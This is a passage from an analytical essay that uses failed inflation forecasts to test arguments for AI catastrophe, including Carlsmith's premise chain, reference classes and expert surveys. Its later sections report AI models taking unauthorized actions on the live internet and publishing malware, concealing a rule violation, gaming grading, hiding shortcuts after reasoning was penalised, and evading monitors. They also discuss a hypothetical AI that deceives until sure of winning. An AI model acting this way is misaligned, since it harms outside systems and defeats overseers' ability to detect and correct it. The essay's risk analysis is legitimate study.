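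Their proposed mechanism looks worse than their predicted date. A loan doesn't reduce the banking system's total reserves, because when the borrower spends the money, the reserves just move to another bank. Lending used to reduce *spare* reserves by raising the amount banks had to hold, but the Fed cut that requirement to zero in March 2020. Replying to a critic at the Financial Times in *QE and Inflation*, Steil and Della Rocca explained that reserves fell in 2020 because the Treasury was selling bonds and building up cash in its account at the Fed. That buildup is a sign of government spending to come, but weak evidence of whether banks were lending. *QE and Inflation* also reported that by December 2021 lending was growing at its fastest pace since 2012, apart from the start of the pandemic. Inflation had risen sharply months earlier, so a lending boom can't have started it.

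The most detailed study of the causes is *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), by Bernanke, who had received the 2010 letter, and Blanchard, who had given one of the 2021 warnings. They used mostly pre-pandemic data to estimate how wages, prices and expectations affect one another, then worked out how much of the inflation came from energy prices, food prices, shortages of particular goods and a tight labor market. They measured shortages by how often Americans searched Google for "shortage", a measure that tracked the trouble in the car industry well.

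Shortages were the largest cause of inflation in spring 2021. Energy prices explain much of the rise from late 2021 to mid-2022. The tight labor market contributed very little at first, though its share was growing by early 2023. Without these shocks, inflation would probably have stayed at around 2% or a little higher.

The study makes it possible to check the steps that Blanchard and Summers had feared.

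| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| The labor market becomes very tight | Yes. Vacancies per unemployed worker rose from 1.2 before the pandemic to a peak of 1.9 |
| Wages respond much more strongly than in the past | No. The relation from before the pandemic predicted wages fairly well |
| People come to expect lasting high inflation | Only slightly |
| Inflation rises | Yes, by more than the critics had warned |

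Two steps in the predicted mechanism failed, but inflation rose anyway through a different one. Blanchard's own study therefore concludes that he was right about inflation but largely wrong about how it would start. Bernanke and Blanchard (2024) summarized a joint project in which ten other central banks applied the model to their own economies. According to Axios' *Top economists give clues on what's next for global inflation* (2024), they wrote that tight labor markets "played almost no role in the inflation takeoff" but have longer-lasting effects than the price shocks.

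I would give Summers more credit than this suggests. The model takes energy prices and shortages as given, although Bernanke and Blanchard think strong demand, including demand from the stimulus, helped cause both. Summers had argued from total demand and total supply, so a shortage of cars when households have money to spend is roughly what he meant. But he had expected overheating to cause inflation in 2022, and in June 2021 he told PBS that it had come "much faster, much sooner than I had predicted" (*Lawrence Summers*, 2021). An outcome that arrives too early for the proposed mechanism probably has some other cause as well.

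Economists still disagree about how much government policy caused the post-pandemic inflation. Cochrane, in *Inflation Past, Present, and Future*, attributes it fundamentally to $5 trillion of government handouts. The Bank for International Settlements reported in *Does money growth help explain recent inflation surge* (2023) that countries where money grew faster had markedly higher inflation, which gives some support to the old idea that money matters. Borio, Hofmann and Zakrajšek found in *Money growth and the post-pandemic inflation surge* (2024) that, outside countries with very high inflation, this link held in 2021 and 2022 but then faded. They also found that money growth and inflation move one for one when inflation is high and are almost unrelated when it is low. That may be why predicting inflation from money growth seemed to work in the 1970s but did so badly in the 2010s.

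### Whether 2021 vindicates the letter of 2010

The signatories of the 2010 open letter were objecting to a particular $600 billion of bond purchases at a time of high unemployment. They could point out that prices did rise after the Fed again bought bonds on an enormous scale from 2020. But the 2021 inflation is fair evidence only for the broader claim that creating money can lead to inflation in some circumstances, which hardly anyone denied in 2010.

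The pandemic payments also didn't depend on bank lending, the step that had failed after 2008, because the government put money directly into people's accounts. The older reserves are unlikely to have caused delayed inflation, because the Fed had withdrawn about half of them between 2014 and 2019. The payments, the shortage of computer chips for cars and the war in Ukraine would presumably have happened even if Bernanke had taken the signatories' advice.

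Summers's method also deserves credit for not giving the same answer every time. He compared the size of the stimulus with the shortfall in demand. In 2009 he concluded that the stimulus was in no danger of being too large, and likened the risk to that of his diet making him anorexic. In 2021 the same comparison led him to worry that it was too large. Laffer's mechanism would have given cause for alarm in both years, since the monetary base had jumped both times.

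### How to check a chain of causes

These cases suggest a procedure for anyone who has to judge a forecast before its deadline:

1. Write down every step between now and the outcome. Separate the steps that are true by definition, like MV = PY, from those that depend on what people will decide to do.
2. Find the step you would be least willing to bet on. Ask in particular whether anything has changed since the evidence for it was collected, as the Fed's rules on interest did in October 2008.
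3. Find a serious person who rejects the forecast, and ask what they expect to see at that step.
4. Look. If the two sides expect different things but the evidence isn't in yet, set a date for looking again.

A reader of the open letter could have done this in November 2010. The weakest step was bank lending. Laffer and Krugman had made opposite predictions about it, and two years of data favoured Krugman. Lending could still have taken off once the economy recovered. If the reader gave that a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2015, the chance of high inflation by this route was at most 20%, because a chain of causes can't be more likely than its least likely step. Allowing for the Fed raising the interest rate on reserves would have lowered the chance further.

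The words "by this route" matter because someone who relied on this procedure alone in early 2021 would have been misled. The weakest step in Blanchard's warning was that wages would respond unusually strongly. Someone who doubted this would have been right, but would still have been surprised when car and petrol prices rose. So besides estimating the risk from the route a forecaster describes, we need a second estimate for all the routes nobody has described. It also helps to track the outcome directly. Core inflation had reached 3.5% by May 2021, well before anyone had worked out what was causing it.

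## Checking the steps from capable AI to catastrophe

The inflation forecasts of 2009 failed because banks did not lend out their new reserves, and a reader could have found that weak step by writing the argument out. We can do the same with the usual argument for AI catastrophe:

1. AI systems become better than people at most tasks, including those that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion.
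2. Companies and governments build such systems and let them act in the world.
3. Some of the systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
4. People don't notice this, or don't correct it in time.
5. The systems gain so much power that people can never take it back.

### Six premises and their product

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates how likely a chain much like this one is to end in catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He gave each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

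| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and outdoes the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
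| Some systems in use do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Modest increases in the premises are enough to double the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise the product to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each would lower it to 1.8%. The same change in percentage points has a larger effect on a premise with a lower probability. Raising either of the 40% figures to 50% increases the product by a quarter, whereas raising the last premise from 95% to 100% hardly changes it. When Carlsmith tried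 low and high figures for all of the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Soares, who later co-wrote the book with Yudkowsky, gave much higher figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a shorter version of the argument with three premises: people can build such AI by 2070, safe versions are much harder to build, and unsafe ones disempower humanity. Carlsmith had given these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

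His total is about 17 times as high. The first premise accounts for a factor of only 1.3, the second for 2.7 and the third for almost 5. So they disagreed mainly about whether people could make the technology safe and whether unsafe systems would win, and fairly little about when it would arrive.

### Long chains and vivid stories

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate a probability by multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps. *Multiple stage fallacy*, on the explainer site Arbital, gives his main example. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so a 2% chance overall. By the following March Trump had got through four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

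Silver's 2% may have been reasonable in August, as Arbital acknowledges, since unlikely things do happen. Any mistake was more likely in his estimates for the later stages. Anyone who had seen Trump get through the first four stages would have learned that he was a much stronger candidate than he had seemed, and should have raised his chances of getting through the last two. That adjustment is hard to make in advance, when the early wins are only imagined.

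The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of two dangerous steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the true chance of both is 41%, because the steps tend to happen together.

People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and six at 90% to 53%, though few people could say why they chose 80% over 90%. And a list of steps can omit other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith knew about these problems. He made his probabilities conditional, tried versions with fewer premises and with the premises reversed, and would have added a percentage point or two for other routes. The versions agreed, but this is weak support because he deliberately kept his figures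 consistent.

These errors come from the probabilities people assign to the steps, not from multiplying them. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the product is by definition the probability of the whole chain.

Stories tend to push estimates the other way. Each detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, the company does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects that AI started a plague. Kraus finds this implausible in a world with AI that capable. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He thought such specific visions of the future are generally wrong.

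Someone who thinks an AI like Sable is a real danger can answer that the story describes only one of many routes to catastrophe, and that any one of them would be enough. This is fair, but long lists of routes have the opposite problem from long chains. Twenty independent routes with a 2% chance each give a 33% chance of catastrophe, while twenty with a 0.5% chance each give less than 10%. Hardly anyone can tell a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance by intuition.

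### Why the product has a wide spread

Even someone who avoids both mistakes will be unsure of each factor, and the uncertainty grows when the factors are multiplied. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports a survey of 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. The survey used a chain based on Carlsmith's and asked respondents to assume that someone builds human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. The essay then simulated 5,000 chains, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step. About half of the chains gave a chance of catastrophe below 3%, and about 5% of them gave a chance of 50% or more.

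This happens because a chain of steps can't be more likely than its least likely step, so high estimates for the other steps can't make up for a single very low one.

The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is misleading, however, because it is the geometric mean of the simulated risks, which gives very low values a lot of influence. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 10%, but the geometric mean is 1.4%. The ordinary average of the simulated risks should still be close to 19%, so their wide spread is no reason to think the danger is a tenth of what the survey suggested. The spread does make it worth finding out whether the true risk is high or low, and the survey results suggest looking at whether AI's misuse of power would grow until people lost control permanently. This was the only step on which self-described experts differed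 much from the whole group. Experts gave it 76% on average, and the whole group gave it 57%.

### Able systems with power to act

The first two steps look much less doubtful than they did in 2021. AI has since won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and single Claude models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time in cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic later examined. People also let such systems act outside the laboratory. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in one test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. If we treat Carlsmith's first two premises as certain and keep his other probabilities, his 5% estimate rises to almost 10%.

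An AI that is good at tasks may still be unable to defeat humanity. Kraus points out that even a superhuman AI might need slow experiments to invent new weapons, and that by then there might be billions of other capable AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those AIs on their side either.

### Aims that nobody intended

The most detailed recent evidence on unintended aims is in an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the real internet. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation while it published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

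The model had plenty of evidence that the system was real. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with stronger hints, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, by which it means a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

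These incidents support the third step only in a limited sense. Nobody at Anthropic wanted a model that would talk itself into attacking strangers. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to stop the exercise. One model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the episode. This looks like too much persistence, which is a different and less serious problem than an AI that wants power for some purpose of its own.

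The evidence on Google's models is also mixed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring when tests gave it an opportunity and a temptation to do so, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post about an earlier Google model, describes something closer to deceit. The model recognized a clear rule in its written reasoning, considered an answer that would have obeyed it, then broke the rule and concealed this from the user. That is one example from a demonstration program, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

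### Noticing and correcting problems

Barnett and colleagues are optimistic mainly because repeated patching made OpenAI's models more controllable. They stress that this didn't require a general solution to alignment.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that fixes work. When Anthropic recreated the main features of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced biased reasoning on a test that wasn't part of the training. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real case.

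But developers can fix only what they notice, and their record of noticing problems is worse. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed an incident from January 2026 that Anthropic found only in August. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as bad. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat everything as simulated. Another type, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

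A badly designed fix can also make the next problem harder to see. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the fix by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it had worked.

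### From damage to permanent loss of control

Incidents so far provide little evidence about the last step, from serious damage to the permanent defeat of humanity, because people remained in control throughout. Carlsmith gave this step a 40% chance. His threshold for serious damage, $1 trillion, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of such a defeat. He expected smaller disasters to lead to recalls, laws and perhaps international bans, and noted that people have held back from human cloning and, after several accidents, from nuclear power.

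He also gave reasons why this might not be enough. A company that accepts a less capable system for the sake of safety may lose business to less careful competitors. If AI speeds up its own development, people will have less time to learn from each failure. And some systems might keep behaving well long after release because an open bid for power is not yet worth the risk.

### Is evolution a fair analogy for training?

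Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to develop unintended aims mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, but nobody could easily have predicted from that that it would produce people who crave ice cream. They think training will likewise leave AIs with preferences that are "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly different from ours.

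Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts all the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, which they think is closer to how a person learns. A child raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, try out test cases and change course.

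The best reply is that developers can adjust every number in a model but can't choose its aims, because they can score only its behaviour. A child taught that interest is immoral may believe it or may only have learned not to get caught, and the parents would see the same behaviour either way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different goals could lead a chatbot to act friendly in training, and that these goals could have very different results elsewhere.

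The objection seriously weakens the analogy as a reason for near certainty. The reply shows that a mismatch is possible, but not how often one will happen or how large it will be. The incidents at Anthropic don't fit either side's account very well. The models' behaviour went wrong in a situation that nobody had tested, an exercise in which some signs suggested a simulation and others suggested reality, and the company could not trace it to a single cause in training. So the developers didn't simply get what they trained for. But a model that tries too hard to finish its task is far less surprising than a liking for ice cream would have been to someone who knew only about natural selection.

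### Is there only one try?

The other disputed argument is about whether engineers could correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only before AI becomes able to kill everyone, while failures are survivable, but that the methods have to work afterward "on the first try". The book compares this to launching a space probe, whose defects often show up only when it is too far away to repair.

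Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and that AIs will probably pass through a similar stage. At that stage, AIs could resist control in some circumstances but not others, which would give people time to learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered a similar objection by imagining people who enslave young dragons. They argued that it would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because the grown dragons would roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

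Part of the argument is true almost by definition, like the identity MV = PY. If AIs ever become able to defeat humanity, there will be a first time when they can, and all earlier experience will come from times when they couldn't. This holds even if progress is gradual. The important question is how much of the earlier experience will still apply, and it can't be answered by definition.

It would apply well if the last harmless systems were much like the first dangerous ones and showed their faults openly, but badly if abilities jumped or if an AI with the wrong aims behaved perfectly until it was sure of winning. Carlsmith thought such deception was possible but would require fairly specific conditions. The AI would have to care about what happened after its release, gain enough by waiting, and avoid detection by people looking for exactly this. AIs would also have to judge their own chances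 well. If some overestimated their chances, they would try too early and fail, and people would get a warning, contrary to the one-try argument.

### The step most like bank lending

The inflation forecasts failed because they assumed that banks would use their spare reserves. The most similar step in Carlsmith's argument is his fourth premise, that AIs with unintended aims will use their abilities to seek power over people. Both are claims about what someone will choose to do with a growing capacity, and both rest on a general argument about incentives. Banks earn more by lending more, and an AI can achieve almost any aim better with more power.

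Both also have some mathematics behind them. The money multiplier followed from its assumptions, but one of them, that reserves earn no interest, stopped being true in October 2008. Several researchers have proved theorems meant to show that AIs will tend to seek power across many different goals. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges that many of these theorems face. As with the multiplier, someone has to check whether the theorems' assumptions hold for real AIs.

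Laffer thought that banks were already lending, so two years of idle reserves counted heavily against him. The absence of open power-seeking is weaker evidence against predictions that AI will seek power, because an AI that understood its situation might hold back for years. But it is still some evidence. Claude Mythos 5 was reckless and made no attempt to hide what it did, so it does not look like a system that was waiting for the right time to act. If models like it wanted power for themselves, we would expect to have seen some clumsy attempts to get it.

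| What to look at | If unintended aims lead to power-seeking | If models mainly over-pursue their tasks | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access or money that a model gains while working | More than the task needs, and the model tries to keep it | Only what seems useful for the task | In the four incidents, no goals beyond the task |
| Concealment | Becomes more common and more skilful | Rare, and mostly about finishing or grading | None in the four incidents; one reported case with Gemini 3 |
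| More capable models, after known faults are fixed | New kinds of power-seeking keep appearing | Fewer harmful actions overall | From about 80% to about 30% in one recreated incident |

The first row would make the best test. An independent group could set models long tasks that offer chances to gain money, computing power or access the tasks don't require, and count how often the models take these chances and keep what they gain. Developers must not train on the test, and the group should repeat it with each new generation of models. Because models often suspect that a test isn't real, the group should also look for the same behaviour in records of ordinary use. Anthropic has shown that searching hundreds of millions of records is feasible, and has agreed to give METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, wide access for its own investigation of the incidents.

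Carlsmith's 65% for this premise would look too low if taking more than they needed became more common as models grew more capable, and too high if it became less common over several generations, including when models could have got away with it.

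## Choosing a starting probability

New evidence could move Carlsmith's 65% up or down, but the starting probability often matters more than the evidence. In the example of the secret deception tests, a bad result in 2028 would raise the forecaster's confidence in her theory from 30% to 63%. Someone who started at 1% would reach only 4% after the same result.

Forecasters usually recommend starting from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases (the reference class). Economists have a good reference class for banking crises, but nobody has one that fits AI catastrophe. The classes people use instead produce base rates anywhere from 0% to 100%.

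### Three meanings of "anchor"

An anchor is the figure or past episode that an estimate starts from. For example, an insurer estimating the chance that a house will burn down starts with how often similar houses burn, then adjusts for features such as a thatched roof.

Anchoring is the mistake of staying too close to a number that happens to be in mind. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes an experiment in which people estimated how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had just seen a roulette wheel land on a high number gave higher answers.

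Economists use "anchored" in another sense, which has nothing to do with how a forecaster should choose a starting figure. They call inflation expectations anchored if people go on expecting roughly the usual inflation in the long run, even when prices have recently risen much faster. A shopkeeper with anchored expectations treats a jump in fuel prices as temporary and doesn't add it to next year's prices. Bernanke and Blanchard found that long-run expectations rose only slightly in 2021 and 2022, which probably helped inflation to fall again.

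### How often credit booms end in crises

Bezemer looked only at forecasters who were right about 2008. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) counted all the booms they could find, including those that ended without a crisis. For each year from 1950 to 2016 in 42 countries, they recorded how fast debt and prices had grown over the previous three years and checked whether a banking crisis began soon afterwards. They counted a crisis if bank shares fell by more than 30% and many banks failed, or if short-term lenders panicked and pulled their money out of banks.

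The chance that a crisis would begin in a given country in a given year was 4%, or about 12% over three years. The three-year figure was only about 7% if neither debt nor prices had been growing unusually fast, but about 40% if debt growth was in the top fifth of all cases and price growth was in the top third. Greenwood and colleagues measured debt and price growth separately for companies (company debt and share prices) and households (household debt and house prices).

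| Growth over the past three years | Crisis within three years: companies | Crisis within three years: households |
|---|---|---|
| Debt in the middle fifth, prices in the middle third | 8% | 3% |
| Debt in the top fifth, prices in the bottom third | 19% | 28% |
| Debt in the top fifth, prices in the middle third | 19% | 13% |
| Debt in the top fifth, prices in the top third | 45% | 37% |

The United States was in the bottom row for households from 2002 to 2006. Someone who wondered in 2005 whether to believe Roubini or Baker could therefore have started at 37%, before reading either of them. Greenwood and colleagues also found that a crisis is more likely in a country when many other countries are booming too. Allowing for this, they estimated the American chance of a crisis within three years at 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006.

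The researchers already knew about the 2008 crisis when they did this analysis. To see what someone could have learned earlier, they repeated it with data that ended in 2000. The result for companies hardly changed, and the one for households got stronger. When they also used only the earlier data to define fast growth, the results were somewhat weaker, because smaller booms then qualified. So most of the pattern could have been found before the housing boom.

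The percentages are less precise than they look. The 45% comes from 75 cases and the 37% from 114, but many booms are counted more than once. Sweden's company boom of 1987 to 1989, for example, counts three times. Many countries also boomed together in the mid-2000s and then suffered the same crisis. Greenwood and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for this, but the estimate should probably be no more exact than "a third to a half." That range is still a far better starting point than a list of famous crashes.

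### Laffer's choice of the 1970s

Laffer had no such count for his inflation forecast. In his June 2009 column, he wrote that the monetary base had grown ten times as much as in any other expansion of the previous fifty years, which made historical comparisons "difficult if not meaningless". He compared the expansion with the 1970s anyway, and had called an earlier report "1970s Redux". If such comparisons were meaningless, he had no grounds for picking that decade. He probably thought of it first because it was America's last long period of high inflation.

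Krugman's two examples of a growing monetary base without inflation, the United States in the 1930s and Japan more recently, resembled 2009 more closely than the 1970s did. Short-term interest rates were close to zero in both examples and in 2009, but not in the 1970s. Two cases can't support a precise probability, but they were a better reason to start below 50% than the 1970s were to start above it.

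### What bond prices implied

Caplan didn't pick a past episode at all when he bet against Murphy. He started from the prices of TIPS, the government bonds whose payments rise with the CPI. Suppose an ordinary five-year bond yields 3% a year and a five-year TIPS yields 1% on top of inflation. If inflation averages 2%, investors do equally well with either. If they expected 5%, they would sell the ordinary bonds and buy TIPS until the gap between the two yields had widened to about five points. So

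implied inflation = yield on ordinary bonds − yield on TIPS

This figure stayed low for years. It is a good anchor because it combines the views of many people with money at stake and anyone can look it up. After winning, Caplan offered to make the same bet for another six years. He would have won again, even though those years included the start of the post-pandemic surge.

Implied inflation reflects more than the inflation investors expect. Some investors pay extra for protection against inflation, which makes the figure too high, while others pay extra for ordinary bonds because they are easier to sell, which makes it too low. In the panic of late 2008, the figure for ten-year bonds fell almost to zero, largely because investors wanted bonds they could sell easily.

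The implied inflation rate is also an average, while a forecaster of disaster needs a probability. Suppose investors think that inflation over the next five years will average 1.5%, or 10% if things go badly. An implied rate of 2% is then consistent with only about a 6% chance of the bad outcome. But Murphy needed only one twelve-month period of 10% inflation to be right. One such year and four years at 1.5% average 3.2%, so the same bond prices are consistent with a 29% chance of a single bad year. Bond prices were therefore strong evidence against years of very high inflation, but much weaker evidence against one bad year. In 2020, they did not reflect the surge that followed.

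### Looking for past cases like AI

Market prices can't supply a starting probability for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that it would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who doubt that human extinction from AI is an urgent danger, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no reference class can supply one either. They list three classes that people have tried: animal extinctions, past upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. They argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

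They may well be right. But anyone who says that new technologies always turn out fine, or that cleverer species push out the others, is already using a reference class, so the probability each class gives is worth working out.

No invention has killed everyone so far. The simplest way to turn that record into a probability is a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has never happened in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1 ÷ (n + 2). Ten inventions without a disaster give about 8%, a hundred give 1%, and a thousand give 0.1%. The rule assumes that every disaster rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand, which is pessimistic. The answer also depends heavily on how many inventions we consider comparable to AI. There are thousands if AI is like the search engine, but hardly any if it is like the atom bomb.

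Starting probabilities based on displaced species vary even more. Our ancestors met several other human species, such as the Neanderthals, and none of them survives. But only one or two in a hundred of the mammal species alive in 1500 have since died out. Chimpanzees survive but have lost most control over their future, which would count as a catastrophe if it happened to us. No species has ever built its own successor, tested it and kept the ability to turn it off. Using this class also means assuming that AIs will pursue their own aims in competition with ours, which is one of the steps that people disagree about.

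| Reference class | Figure | What using it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand inventions | 0.1% | AI is an ordinary invention |
| Ten inventions that transformed society | 8% | Any rate of disaster was equally likely beforehand |
| Mammal species since 1500 | 1–2% | AI will affect us as we affect the average mammal |
| Other human species | About 100% | AI will compete with us as our ancestors did with Neanderthals |
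| Extinction forecasts whose date has passed | 0% | A forecast that came true would appear in the record |

### Do predictions of doom always fail?

The last row of the table is the most popular argument against AI doom, which is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so they are probably wrong again.

Some warnings of financial disaster have been right, including some made before 2008. In the IMF study, which counted false alarms as well as successes, about 40% of the recessions that the average forecaster predicted for the following year happened. Those forecasters were cautious professionals, and people who sell newsletters about the coming crash probably do much worse.

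Forecasts of human extinction have always failed, but a correct one would have left nobody to record it. If forecasters on a thousand planets each predicted their own planet's extinction and half were right, the history books on the five hundred surviving planets would record only failed extinction forecasts.

Forecasters who were sure of extinction have, as a group, been far too confident. If each of twenty past forecasts had carried a 50% chance of coming true, only about one planet in a million would have survived all twenty. This record is a good reason to distrust someone whose only argument is that the end is near. It is a weaker reason to distrust someone who describes a new way extinction could happen, since a failed forecast about a comet is very weak evidence about how AI companies train their models.

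### What people answer when asked

Many people avoid the problem by starting from a survey of experts. A survey counts opinions, not outcomes, so it can't supply a base rate. But experts might know something the reference classes leave out.

The most careful attempt to estimate this probability is still the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which experts debated for months with "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting shorter-term events. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run it, discussed the results in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reported how 1,321 AI researchers answered a question in a 2023 survey, and put the same question to 241 AI models. Kestin and Soares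 (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
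| AI experts | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| 89 people at the Harvard event | March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment if nobody restrains AI | About 50% before, 70% after |
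| AI models | November 2026 | Same question as the 2023 researchers | 10% |

Most of the variation comes from who answered. People who work on preventing extinction chose that work partly because they think extinction is likely, and people who go to a talk about a book with that title aren't typical either. People who don't take part can also skew the results. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to join.

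The two groups still disagreed after months of argument. During the tournament, the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the nearer-term questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall.

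The AI models' answers were closer together than those of any group of people. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have published, which would make their 241 answers closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones. This can happen among people too, as titotal points out. If a well-known thinker says 5%, others may start from 5%, and it soon looks like a consensus.

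A probability can also change when people repeat it. In September 2026, a senior Anthropic researcher said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans "within the next decade" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Shendruk, in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), criticized the figure for having no data behind it but restated it as a 10% chance by 2030. A 10% risk is about 1% a year when spread over ten years, but about 2.4% a year when spread over the time left before the end of 2030.

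### How wording moved the answers

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates. When it asked for percentages, the median answer was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures are between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers in the tournament.

The institute then asked people from the same group the question differently. It first gave them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

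This could mean that people had greatly overestimated the danger until they saw from the examples what a small probability looks like. Karger thinks something like this happens. He mentioned Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. He also tried the method on his interviewer, who guessed that fewer than one American in a million would die of a bee or wasp sting. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000.

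But the second set of answers may be just as arbitrary. In a later survey, the institute removed the lowest odds from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest odds that remained. They may only have meant "very unlikely" and picked a number that seemed to fit. We also can't tell whether adding examples or asking for odds instead of percentages changed the answers more, because the institute did both at once. The examples improved people's answers about bee stings, which can be checked against the real figure, but nobody can say which of the two medians for AI is closer to the truth.

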